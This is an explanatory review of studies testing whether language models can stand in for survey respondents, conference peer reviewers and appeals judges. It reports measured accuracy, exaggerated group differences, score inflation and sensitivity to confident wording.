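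One remedy is to keep every rater's verdict and profile, so that a developer can recalculate the results for any group. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) does this for 1,500 people in many countries, including samples that match the British and American censuses. But the participants were all English-speaking crowd workers, and a sample that matches the census on age and ethnicity can still differ from the public in its willingness to do paid tasks online.

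Even a representative panel can only choose among the answers it sees. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that people's preferences in five countries varied far more than the default replies of a range of language models. If both replies in a pair reflect the same values, a rater with different values cannot express them by choosing, and a model trained on the choices cannot learn those values.

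Asking raters to judge on other people's behalf doesn't solve the problem. Rastogi and colleagues also asked raters how harmful others would find each image, and the differences between groups shrank. The probability for Black and White raters fell from 0.57 to 0.53. *Just a strange pic* (2025) points out that such tasks seldom specify who the "others" are, so one rater may picture the general public while another pictures a particular minority.

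### How a synthetic respondent works

A synthetic respondent costs far less than a paid rater and can represent people who are hard to recruit. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), for example, simulates how Canadian adults with different skills would evaluate their country's national AI strategy. Researchers usually proceed as follows:

1. They take a profile from a real survey, such as a person's age, sex, education, income, region and political views. Some instead combine these characteristics themselves.
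2. They turn the profile into a short description, called a persona, and put it in a prompt.
3. They add a survey question with its answer options and instruct the model to answer as that person would.
4. They repeat this for hundreds or thousands of personas and tabulate the answers like those of an ordinary survey.

If the profile belongs to a real respondent, researchers can compare the synthetic answer with that person's actual answer. A digital twin is a synthetic respondent built from a much fuller record of one person, such as an interview or answers to hundreds of earlier questions.

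### How a correct average can mislead

A synthetic survey can get every average right and still describe a different public. Take two proposed rules for AI in a country where half the people live in cities:

| | Real public | Synthetic public |
|---|---|---|
| Support rule A | 50% | 50% |
| City residents who support rule A | 60% | 90% |
| Rural residents who support rule A | 40% | 10% |
| Support rule B | 50% | 50% |
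| Support both rules | 25% | 50% |

A government that relied on the synthetic public would expect a bitter conflict between city and countryside, and twice as many supporters for a package of both rules as it would really find. A measure called eta-squared (η²) expresses the exaggeration:

η² = variation between groups / total variation

Here it is 0.01 / 0.25, or 4 percent, for the real public and 0.16 / 0.25, or 64 percent, for the synthetic one.

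An average also doesn't measure how much people disagree. On a five-point scale, the average can be 3 because everybody is indifferent or because half the public chose 1 and the other half chose 5.

In an early test published in 2024, Bisbee and colleagues gave ChatGPT the profiles of 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies and asked how warmly each would feel toward groups such as Democrats or Muslims, on a scale from 0 to 100. The overall averages were close to the real ones, but synthetic Democrats and Republicans were more hostile to the other side than real ones, and the synthetic answers varied less than the real ones. Someone who used the synthetic answers to plan a survey on whether this hostility had grown would have concluded that 33 respondents were enough, when the real answers imply roughly 300.

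Bisbee and colleagues also ran regressions, which estimate how an answer changes with one characteristic when the others stay the same. Of the coefficients they estimated from synthetic answers, 48 percent differed significantly from the survey's, and 32 percent of those had the opposite sign. About 15 percent of all coefficients therefore differed significantly and pointed the wrong way. Even so, later researchers have mostly cited the study as evidence that language models reproduce public opinion well, according to Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*

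### One person against a synthetic average

Synthetic averages are sometimes wrong too. In *Synthetic social data*, Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025) had six language models simulate people from Argentina, China, the United Kingdom and the United States answering 15 World Values Survey questions, mostly about the economy and living standards. They then checked whether the average answer of randomly drawn real respondents was closer to the population average than the synthetic average was.

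| Real respondents drawn | Closer than the synthetic average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% |
| 2 | 60.8% |
| 16 | Over 86% |
| 128 | 97.6% |

The synthetic average was thus more accurate than one randomly chosen person but less accurate than the average of two. Real samples are rarely random, but most of the skewed samples that Ivetta and colleagues tried, such as people of a single social class, also came closer than the models more than half the time.

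The models' errors probably varied a good deal between questions. If answers follow a bell curve and the synthetic average misses by the same fraction of their spread on every question, a figure of 47.5 percent for one person implies about 99 percent for 16 people. Ivetta and colleagues found a lower figure for 16 people, which suggests that the models were nearly right on some questions and far off on others. Someone with no real answers to compare would not know on which questions the models were far off.

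However, a developer who pays for an online panel of real people may still get some synthetic answers. Ivetta and colleagues cite research in which about 34 percent of people used AI tools to help answer survey questions.

### Exaggerated groups and tidy opinions

A synthetic respondent should at least predict individuals' answers better than a table of how people with the same demographics usually answer. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) built such a table from half the respondents to two large surveys, then tested the table and four language models on the other half.

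| Survey | Best language model | Lookup table | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (US), 10 questions | 58.9% | 58.9% | 62.2% |
| World Values Survey, 16 questions | 27.7% | 38.8% | Higher than every language model |

The percentages measure exact matches with a person's answer, which are hard to achieve on the World Values Survey's ten-point scales. Giving partial credit for near misses did not put the models ahead.

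The table has a big advantage because it contains thousands of real answers to the same question. A developer who already had those would hardly need a simulation. Matching the table on American attitudes is therefore a respectable result, although the models may have seen published results of these surveys in training. The result on the World Values Survey is poor by any standard.

Chen and colleagues also found that the models exaggerated differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent in the synthetic answers. On the World Values Survey, people with different levels of education differ by less than 5 points on whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers, the gap was 74 points. A team that used this model to find the group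 with the most extreme view would have picked the wrong group in half of the American comparisons and 72 percent of the international ones.

Part of this exaggeration arises because Chen and colleagues asked the models for the answer a person with a given profile would give. If 55 percent of conservatives would choose "only some" confidence in banks, that answer is the best guess for every conservative, so even a perfect guesser would make all conservatives look alike. Small samples add to the exaggeration. The models answered for only about 100 people per question, and if those people fall into seven political groups, chance alone produces an η² of about 6 percent. That is close to the typical excess on the American questions, but it cannot explain 67 percent. The exaggeration also persisted when Chen and colleagues asked the models for the probability of each answer, which removes the need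 for a best guess.

A much larger study, *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026), confirms the pattern. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini to simulate 14,000 Europeans from 28 countries based on their profiles, then compared the simulated answers to 15 attitude questions with the people's own. The profiles predicted 19 percent of the variation in the people's answers, but 70 percent in Gemini's and 73 percent in GPT-5-mini's.

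The synthetic answers correlated 0.59 (Gemini) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini) with the typical answer for a profile, but only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answer. The second pair is low partly because people's own answers correlated only 0.44 with the typical answer for their profile, which is about the best any surrogate could do with the same information. When the model was asked again, its answers varied only 12 percent as much as those of real people with the same profile, so repeated sampling did not reproduce the differences between individuals.

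The synthetic opinions also fitted together too neatly. Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio. It starts from a principal component analysis, which replaces the 15 answers with 15 uncorrelated combinations of them. If λ₁ to λ₁₅ are the variances of these combinations, then

participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λ₁₅)² / (λ₁² + … + λ₁₅²)

The result is 15 if the answers are all unrelated and 1 if they all rise and fall together. It was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. Careless answers also raise the figure, so people's real opinions are probably somewhat more connected than the answers they gave.

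Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, found the same with 28 language models and 52 questions from the 2024 General Social Survey. A single dimension explained too much of the variation in the synthetic answers, which lacked the secondary patterns in people's opinions. A synthetic public contains too few people who, for example, want strict rules for AI and loose ones for guns, and such people often decide whether a compromise can succeed.

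Shor and colleagues also found the worst predictions for people with unusual combinations of views or traits. They tested 18 models on American policy questions, and the models relied heavily on party stereotypes and did much worse for rare groups such as Black Republicans. This undermines one of the main arguments for synthetic respondents, that they can represent people whom surveys struggle to reach. It also resembles the dialect gap in simulated customers, where one simulator suited some groups better than others. Changing only the order of the facts in a profile sometimes moved the overall result by ten points or more.

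### Asking for the whole distribution

Many of these errors shrink when researchers ask the model what share of a group would choose each option, instead of simulating individuals. If 60 percent of a group supports a policy and the model gives every persona the most likely answer, simulated support will be 100 percent.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared two ways of using GPT-4o-mini to predict how groups of people answer survey questions. They took 84 policy questions from a survey of about 60,000 Americans and divided the respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology, which gave 1,680 combinations of group and question. For each combination, they had the model answer 20 times as a member of the group, and separately asked it for the distribution of the group's answers.

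Asking the model for the distribution directly was more accurate than simulating individuals in 77.3 percent of cases, and it cost much less. The simulated individuals often all gave the same answer, while the distributions the model produced directly were on average only slightly too wide. Simulating individuals did better mainly where the real group was almost unanimous.

Another advantage is that the errors are partly predictable. Gong and colleagues could predict about half of the variation in error on questions they had held back, using only the question's wording and the group. They could not do this for simulated individuals. A pollster could use such forecasts to decide which questions need real respondents, although errors in the average answer were harder to predict than errors in the spread of answers.

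The remaining error was considerable, with an average distance from the real distribution of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a yes-or-no question, that is roughly like predicting 59 percent support when the true figure is 50, whereas a random sample of 1,000 people would usually come within three points. The model did worse on conservatives than on moderates, and its training data may have included summaries of the survey. But GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even when Gong and colleagues used it.

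Newer systems do better. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes one that runs on a laptop. The paper measures error by total variation distance, the share of respondents who would have to change their answer for two distributions to match. On new questions, the system's error was 4.7 percent, compared with 3.7 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5, both of which were given a few examples. On held-out questions from surveys it had trained on, the laptop system's error was 4.5 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for a statistical model that used demographics. The laptop system also predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84 percent of the time, and the statistical model 77 percent.

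So a language model can add predictive information to demographics when the goal is to predict the answers of a group rather than a person. Commercial researchers have found similar uses. Suchecki and Florès describe a test by Maier and colleagues on 57 surveys about personal-care products. A model wrote a free-text reaction, and a program then converted it to a rating. The method reproduced people's ranking of the products at about 90 percent of the reliability of repeated human surveys, with a realistic spread of answers. That may be enough for a developer who only wants to know which of several designs the public would like best.

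### Digital twins

Richer information about each person helps, but how much it helps depends on the measure. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people and built an agent from each interview, in work now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). According to *Conditional Endorsement*, the agents reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

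The 85 percent is relative to how often people repeat their own answers. If people repeat 80 percent of them, the agents matched 68 percent. The lookup table of Chen and colleagues matched 59 percent on its ten questions from the same survey. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ, but it suggests that interviews do improve accuracy, though by less than the 85 percent figure implies.

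Later studies of digital twins seem much less encouraging. Suchecki and Florès cite a project by Peng and colleagues that ran 19 studies with twins built from detailed data about individuals. The correlation between a twin's answers and those of its human counterpart averaged about 0.2, and the twins' answers again varied less than people's.

The two results can both be true. A twin can score well on accuracy, as on percent agreement, by giving the most common answer, but it scores well on a correlation across people only if it predicts how they differ. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) therefore measures separately how well twins predict differences between people on one question and differences between one person's answers to many questions. The studies also asked about different things, and twins may do better on familiar survey questions than in new experiments.

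Adding detail to personas may never close the gap completely. In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) argue that people behave differently in different situations, while a persona represents identity as fixed. They prove, under two assumptions, that even very detailed fixed personas must miss what is distinctive about how a particular population acts in a particular situation. The result depends on those assumptions, but it fits Peng and colleagues' finding that richer data made twins more varied without recovering individuals' exact answers.

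Synthetic raters have had little success with safety verdicts so far. Rastogi and colleagues told a small Gemma model to rate images as a member of each of their 30 groups. Its ratings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.23 with those of the real group, compared with 0.02 without demographics in the prompt. The improvement may not reflect knowledge of the groups, since 0.02 suggests that the model was hardly rating harm at all without a persona. The human raters also agreed little with one another, with an alpha of 0.24, so even an excellent surrogate would have correlated only modestly with a single rater.

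### Predicting a public and consulting it

Suppose a future model could predict every citizen's answer to every survey question. A developer could then learn what the public thinks of a product without asking anyone. But the public would still have had no say in it, which is also why a government would have to hold a referendum even if it could predict the result perfectly.

One reason is that a prediction covers only the questions someone thought to ask. Oesterling and colleagues found that some DICES raters objected when a chatbot responded to a harmful claim by changing the subject or asking a friendly follow-up question instead of contradicting it. These replies were officially labeled safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them, so the raters' objections exposed a gap in it. Synthetic respondents that give the typical answer for each profile are less likely to reveal such gaps.

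People also change their minds when they learn more or talk to one another. The grant reviewers whom Pier and colleagues filmed revised their scores after discussion, and separate panels moved in different directions. Many questions about AI are ones the public has barely considered, and a survey of first impressions, whether from real or synthetic respondents, cannot show what people would conclude after debating them.

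Hiring paid raters is not the same as consulting the public. The raters give verdicts, but the developer writes the questions, chooses the groups and decides how to combine the results. Oesterling and colleagues argue that when groups hold different values, developers need to deliberate about how to accommodate them, because better instructions or quality control won't resolve those differences. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends getting feedback from affected communities, and recording their disagreements where appropriate, so that benchmarks come closer to the harms people experience. It supports this recommendation with an illustrative example rather than a test.

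Synthetic respondents can still improve a consultation. Suchecki and Florès consider them suitable for testing questionnaires, exploring which way opinion leans and comparing broad segments of a population. A government could use simulated citizens to find confusing passages in a draft AI strategy before publishing it. It would still have to ask real citizens whether they accept the strategy, and be prepared to change it if they don't.

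## Do simulated peer reviewers reach the decisions of real review panels?

Unlike most official bodies, machine learning conferences reveal a lot about how they reach decisions. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), for example, publishes its submissions, reviewers' scores and decisions, even for rejected papers. Researchers can therefore have a language model review the same papers and compare its decisions with the conference's.

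The result matters to authors because some already use models as mock reviewers before they submit. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) describes pilots of a Google feedback tool at two 2026 conferences, in which 92.1 percent of participants found the feedback helpful and 35.4 percent of theory-paper authors discovered gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Authors who trust such feedback will probably also want to know whether their paper will be accepted.

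### How a conference decides

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, describe the process at ICML, another leading machine learning conference. In 2026 it received 24,661 submissions and accepted 26.6 percent of them. For most papers, the decision took four steps:

1. Several reviewers read the paper, score it and recommend a decision.
2. An area chair leads a discussion among the reviewers, summarizes their views in a meta-review and makes a recommendation.
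3. Senior area chairs discuss borderline papers and try to keep decisions consistent.
4. The four program chairs make the final decisions.

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) points out that chairs consider not only scores but also how well reviewers justify unusual ones and how many papers compete in the same area. Chairs may reject a paper with high scores because of the weaknesses reviewers describe.

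A simulated reviewer usually reads the paper and returns a review and a score without seeing the authors' reply, the other reviews or the competing papers. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated more of the review process, with three reviewers, a reply from the authors, revised reviews and a meta-review. But a single model played every role, and the simulation accepted all papers with an average score of at least 6, however many there were.

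### Accepted, rejected and oral papers

Most accepted papers at ICLR appear as posters, and about 4 percent of them become talks, or oral papers. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, collected 100 oral, 100 poster and 100 rejected papers on similar topics from ICLR 2026. Three models reviewed each paper once, with the same instructions. These were the median ratings:

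| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Average of human reviewers | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |

All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none distinguished oral papers from posters. Human ratings ran from 0 to 10, while no model gave a 0 or a 10. If most accepted papers get the same rating, the ratings cannot show which are best.

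The AUROC is a common measure of how well scores separate two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez do not use this measure, but it can be roughly calculated from their test statistics. Those statistics fit 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers, not the 200 and 100 that the paper describes. If the smaller numbers are right, the AUROC was 0.79 for GPT-5.4, 0.75 for Claude, 0.69 for Gemini and 0.92 for the human average.

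The chairs saw the human ratings when they made their decisions, so the human figure is not a fair standard for the models. This also helps explain why the human ratings separated oral papers from posters. A different panel might not have chosen the same oral papers, since the two NeurIPS committees of 2021 rarely agreed on which papers deserved talks or spotlights.

Three other studies of ICLR 2026 allow a comparison:

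- Georgantas (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, tested AIPR, a commercial reviewing tool, and compared it with a one-paragraph prompt to the same model. Georgantas founded AIPR, but registered the hypotheses before comparing any scores with decisions.
- Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other models score 504 papers, half of them accepted.
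- Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, used the conference's own reviews, 21 percent of which a detector had classified as AI-generated. They compared the two kinds of review on 8,015 papers that had both.

| Scores | Study | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| AIPR with GPT-5.4 | Georgantas | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 with a one-paragraph prompt | Georgantas | 0.80 |
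| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Macharla Vasu and colleagues | 0.71 |
| AI-generated official reviews | Baumann and colleagues | 0.71 |
| Other official reviews | Baumann and colleagues | 0.82 |

The difference between AIPR and the simple prompt was not statistically significant. The comparison by Baumann and colleagues provides little evidence about models' own scores, because a person may have chosen the score that accompanied an AI-generated text.

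Georgantas's results also support the finding about oral papers. The numbers of oral papers, posters and rejected papers in each score band imply an AUROC of about 0.79 for separating posters from rejected papers, but only 0.58 for separating oral papers from posters.

The accuracy figures in *LLM-REVal* come from a validation set that left out many of the hardest cases. Its 100 ICLR submissions were all either rejected papers with official scores of 4 or less or accepted papers with scores of 6 or more. On this set, GPT-5.5 predicted 80 percent of the decisions correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 66 percent.

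Accepted papers also made up half of the set, a larger share than at a real conference. If a model correctly classified 80 percent of accepted papers and 80 percent of rejected papers at a conference with ICML's acceptance rate, only 59 percent of the papers it approved would get in. A model that predicted rejection for every paper would be right 73 percent of the time.

Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging accuracy on accepted papers with accuracy on rejected papers. Georgantas's one-paragraph prompt achieved 72 percent with a cutoff of 60 out of 100. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, one committee predicted the other's decisions with a balanced accuracy of about 67 percent. A good model may therefore already match a panel's decisions about as well as a second panel would. The comparison is rough because a third of the accepted papers in Georgantas's sample were oral papers,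 far more than at the real conference.

Results depend heavily on the model. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), the correlation between a model's scores and the average human scores on 50 ICLR papers ranged from 0.62 for one model to about zero for another. In *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025), Li, Hu and colleagues used an older system, which they built on GPT-4o, to choose papers from the 290 submissions to a 2024 conference on wireless computing. Its choices overlapped with the conference's by 38.6 percent on average. That may be little better than chance, because the expected overlap for a random selection of the same size equals the conference's acceptance rate.

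None of these studies used the newest models, partly because a fair test needs a model whose training data ended before the decisions became public.

### Several simulated reviewers are not a panel

Combining several AI reviewers helps less than combining several people. On 60 ICLR papers, Baumann and colleagues found that AI scores correlated only 0.15 with human scores. According to Hatzel and colleagues, human reviewers in the same study agreed with one another about as little, with a correlation of 0.14. The AI reviewers correlated 0.49 with one another, so they shared opinions that people did not.

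If these figures describe single reviewers, they show what averaging can achieve. When n reviewers correlate a with one another and b with a new human reviewer, their average correlates with the new reviewer by

b√n / √(1 + (n − 1)a)

| Number of reviewers | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

A single AI reviewer predicts a new human reviewer's judgment as well as another person does, but ten AI reviewers do much worse than ten people. The AI reviewers' comments are also repetitive. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7 percent of the papers, while the most common phrases in the official reviews appeared in fewer than 1 percent.

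Reviewers on real panels are also increasingly using language models. In a survey of ICML 2026 reviewers who were forbidden to use language models, 22.5 percent said they had used one anyway. A model that matches the decisions of such a panel may therefore partly be matching the output of other models.

### Why weak papers score too high

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, compared GPT-5-mini with human reviewers on 1,441 papers from two conferences. The model gave inflated ratings to papers that people had rated low, but came closer to people's ratings of better papers. A model with a narrow range of scores can easily produce this pattern. For example, suppose its scores follow this rule:

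model's score = 8 − (8 − human average) / 2

A paper that people rate 8 also gets 8 from the model, but one that people rate 3 gets 5.5.

Even a perfect surrogate would look somewhat generous on the papers with the lowest human scores, because some of those papers happened to get harsh reviewers. This regression to the mean should also have made the model look too strict on the papers with the highest human scores. It did not, so the model was probably generous overall as well.

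Another cause is that some faults are hard to see in the text. Georgantas found that AIPR overrated weak papers mostly when reviewers had doubted the importance of the contribution, or when finding the fault would have required an experiment or a new derivation.

Only some models are too generous. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave rejected papers about the same ratings as people did, while Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that Gemini rated them higher. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues gave six models lightly rewritten versions of the same 504 papers, the models' average scores ranged from 3.6 for GPT-5.5 to 8.0 for Qwen3 VL. At the study's cutoff of 4.5, Qwen3 VL would have accepted nearly every paper.

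Inflated scores can still rank papers sensibly. AIPR had the best AUROC in the table above, but with a cutoff of 60 it would have accepted almost every paper, and its balanced accuracy was only 51 percent. Its low scores are more informative than its high ones. A version with a smaller model scored 300 papers and put 59 in its lowest band. At ICLR's real acceptance rate, about 96 percent of papers in that band would be rejected, but so would more than a third of those in the highest band.

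Hatzel and colleagues found that models were poor at predicting exact scores. They tested six models with five prompts on 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing system for computational linguistics that scores papers from 1 to 5. Predicting 2.5 for every paper gave an average error of 0.68 points. The best combination of model and prompt had an error of 0.65, but no model averaged below 0.68 across the five prompts. One model's scores had a correlation of 0.28 with human scores, slightly above the 0.26 between human reviewers. However, Hatzel and colleagues compared each AI score with the closest human score for that paper, which favors the models.

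### What simulated reviewers prefer

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues had models write 100 papers on the same topics as 100 real ICLR submissions. All three AI reviewers scored the AI-written papers higher, by 0.14 to 0.33 points on average, and accepted them at rates 9 to 24 percentage points higher. Yet the system had only predicted the results in the AI-written papers, without running the experiments.

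People seemed to disagree with the models. Thirteen annotators with graduate training compared the 15 pairs of papers on which the models had most strongly favored the AI-written paper. Without knowing which papers were AI-written, they preferred the human paper in 56.7 percent of judgments and the AI-written one in 33.3 percent. Because the pairs were chosen this way, the result does not show how often people and models disagree in general.

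The AI reviewers also gave lower scores to papers that expose failures, such as bias audits and studies of attacks on language models. The evidence for this is better because it uses real conference scores. Li, Gu and colleagues matched each of these papers with one that proposed a new method and had the same human score. The models rated the papers about failures 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. An author who relied on a mock reviewer like this might drop a paper that a real panel would have accepted.

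### Revising a paper to please a model

If authors know that a model will score their paper, they can revise it until the score rises. Hatzel and colleagues automated this with Qwen3.6-35B. In each of ten rounds, the model reviewed the paper, proposed an edit in response and checked that the edit was a permitted type. The researchers tried three sets of editing instructions and also had the model rescore the unedited papers.

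| Instructions | Score rose | No change | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27.1% | 44.7% | 28.2% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36.0% | 41.7% | 22.4% |
| Default, with deeper changes neither invited nor forbidden | 30.6% | 44.1% | 25.3% |
| Any edit, including invented results | 35.6% | 35.9% | 28.5% |

In the paper's main result, 36 percent of scores rose after cosmetic editing, but 27 percent rose without any edits because the model's scores varied from run to run. Cosmetic editing therefore adds only about nine percentage points. Allowing the model to invent results did not help more, perhaps because the model seldom did so. It mostly expanded the description of the methods, which may have introduced inconsistencies.

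Baumann and colleagues report a larger effect. They gave a model a paper and an AI review of it, then asked it to rewrite the paper, which cost about 25 cents. Across 24 combinations of prompts and models, the average score rose by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Their prompts did not limit the model to cosmetic changes, and some rewrites added interpretations that the experiments did not support. When Hatzel and colleagues removed the parts of the prompt that could encourage deeper changes, the effect was no longer significant. They also used a different model, so the prompt may not be the only reason for the difference.

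Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested how confident wording affects AI reviewers. They had Claude Opus 5 write a more confident and a more hesitant version of each paper, with instructions to keep the content the same. All six AI reviewers preferred the confident versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0 percent of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8 percent only in the hesitant one.

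Most of this effect comes from lower scores for hesitant writing rather than higher scores for confident writing. All six models scored the hesitant versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. The hesitant versions contained about nine times as many hedging words as the originals, so an author who already writes normally has little to gain from sounding more confident.

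None of these studies sent the edited papers to a real panel, so a real panel might have liked the changes too. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that people give lower ratings to the same research when the English seems non-native. In their tests, the AI reviewers showed almost no such bias. If human reviewers do have this bias, the models fail to predict their ratings but judge the papers more fairly.

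### Useful reviews, good reviews and correct predictions

People who receive AI reviews often like them. The largest test was at AAAI-26, a major AI conference, where each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI reviews cost less than a dollar each. In a survey with 5,834 responses from authors and committee members, 53.9 percent of those asked about the AI reviews considered them useful and 20.2 percent did not.

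Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising new points. They also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors of their own and more nitpicking. In written comments, the most common complaint was poor judgment of a paper's novelty and significance.

The survey was voluntary, and authors supplied 65 percent of the responses about human reviews but 29 percent of those about AI reviews. If authors are harsher than committee members about reviews in general, this imbalance makes the AI reviews look better. It would not affect the ratings from committee members, who preferred AI reviews less strongly than authors did.

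Readers can find a review useful and still miss its mistakes, so Biswas and colleagues measured quality more directly. They planted 783 errors in published papers and used a model to check whether the reviews identified them. The AAAI system found 64 percent of the errors, compared with 43 percent for a single prompt. It found 76 percent of the correctness errors but only 45 percent of the errors about a paper's significance, which fits the complaint in the survey.

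Neither result shows that the system can predict decisions. The AAAI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and only 13.8 percent of the committee members surveyed said that the AI review had changed their evaluation. A good review may also find an error that the panel misses, which makes it a poor predictor of the panel's decision. AIPR's score by itself predicts decisions fairly well but does not show an author what to fix.

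A randomized experiment at ICML in 2026 shows that reviews can improve while the acceptance rate barely changes. Some reviewers were allowed to use language models to understand papers and polish their writing, and others were banned from using them. Kim and colleagues found that permission made reviews 5.5 to 7 percent longer and that area chairs rated them slightly higher. The acceptance rate was 26.5 percent with permission and 27.0 percent without. Because many reviewers broke the ban, the experiment may understate the models' effect.

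## Who can stand in for a judge, a juror or a regulator?

Courts are harder to study than conferences. Most lawsuits settle or end without a published opinion, so published cases are an unrepresentative sample. A language model may also have seen their outcomes in training. Each case has its own facts, so it is hard to tell which ones influenced the judge. Some researchers therefore prepare a single case, vary a few details, and give it to both judges and possible surrogates.

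### A war crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn gave such a case to 31 US federal judges and later to 91 law students. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, then gave it to GPT-4o.

The case closely follows a real one from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military commander had supported an army that committed war crimes, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting them. Participants played an appeals judge and decided whether to affirm or reverse the conviction. The legal question was whether a conviction requires "specific direction," meaning that the commander aimed his support at the crimes themselves.

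Spamann and Klöhn varied two details, which gives a 2×2 design with four versions of the case:

- **Precedent:** Participants read one of two real decisions by the tribunal. One held that specific direction is unnecessary, which supports affirming the conviction. The other held that it is necessary, which supports reversing it.
- **Sympathy:** The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

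Legal scholars call judges formalists if they follow only the law, and realists if they also let morality, policy or personal preference influence them. The tribunal's earlier decisions, though not binding, are a legal reason to rule one way or the other. In Spamann and Klöhn's view, the defendant's conduct after the war is not a legal reason.

GPT-4o decided each version 25 times. The trial judgment was too long for it, so it worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. The table shows how often each group affirmed the conviction, calculated from the differences and regression results that Posner and Saran report.

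| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Affirming | 40% (4 of 10) | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic | Affirming | 100% (7 of 7) | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic | Reversing | 83% (5 of 6) | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 88% (7 of 8) | 61% | 72% |

In three versions the model came within 16 points of the judges. In the fourth, with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent for affirming, it was 60 points above the judges and 9 above the students. The precedent moved the model and the students in the expected direction, but the judges affirmed more often when it supported reversing. Posner and Saran think the judges' result may be an accident of the small sample.

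Neither GPT-4o nor the students would have predicted an individual judge well. A randomly chosen GPT-4o answer would match a judge who saw the same version about 65 percent of the time, and a randomly chosen student's answer about 60 percent. Predicting that every judge would affirm the conviction would have been right for 23 of the 31 judges, or 74 percent, and a forecaster could have chosen that rule in advance because appeals courts affirm most decisions. Even a surrogate that knew the majority's verdict in each version would have matched only 25 judges, which puts the noise ceiling at 81 percent.

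The largest gap comes from only ten judges, but it is too large to be sampling error. The 95 percent confidence interval for 4 out of 10 runs from 12 to 74 percent, well below the model's 100. It is less certain that sympathy caused the gap. When the precedent supported affirming, all six judges who reversed had the sympathetic defendant, which would happen less than 2 percent of the time by chance. But when the precedent supported reversing, sympathy made almost no difference.

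Three of the 31 judges voted to reverse even though their written reasons supported affirming. Spamann and Klöhn corrected these votes, but the mistakes show how noisy a judge's verdict can be after an hour with a long file.

As with the simulated patients, the model's 25 runs are not like 25 different judges. When Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with the same random seeds, 24 of the 100 decisions changed, but the overall pattern did not.

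### Telling the model to decide like a judge

Posner and Saran had already told GPT-4o in the original prompt that it was an appeals judge. They tried several other prompts to bring its decisions closer to those of the federal judges, with little success.

They first asked the model to predict how many of 25 appeals judges would affirm. It predicted 18 in three versions and 17 in the fourth, or 71 percent overall, close to the real judges' 74 percent. But its forecast hardly changed between versions, while the judges' rate ranged from 40 to 100 percent, so it did not predict which version would divide them.

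They then told the model that real judges often consider how sympathetic a defendant is, and that it should do the same. Its explanations described the defendant's work for reconciliation as irrelevant. Sympathy still had no significant effect on its decisions, and the effect of precedent disappeared. The average gap between the model and the judges shrank from 21 to 18 points, but only because precedent had less influence on the model's decisions.

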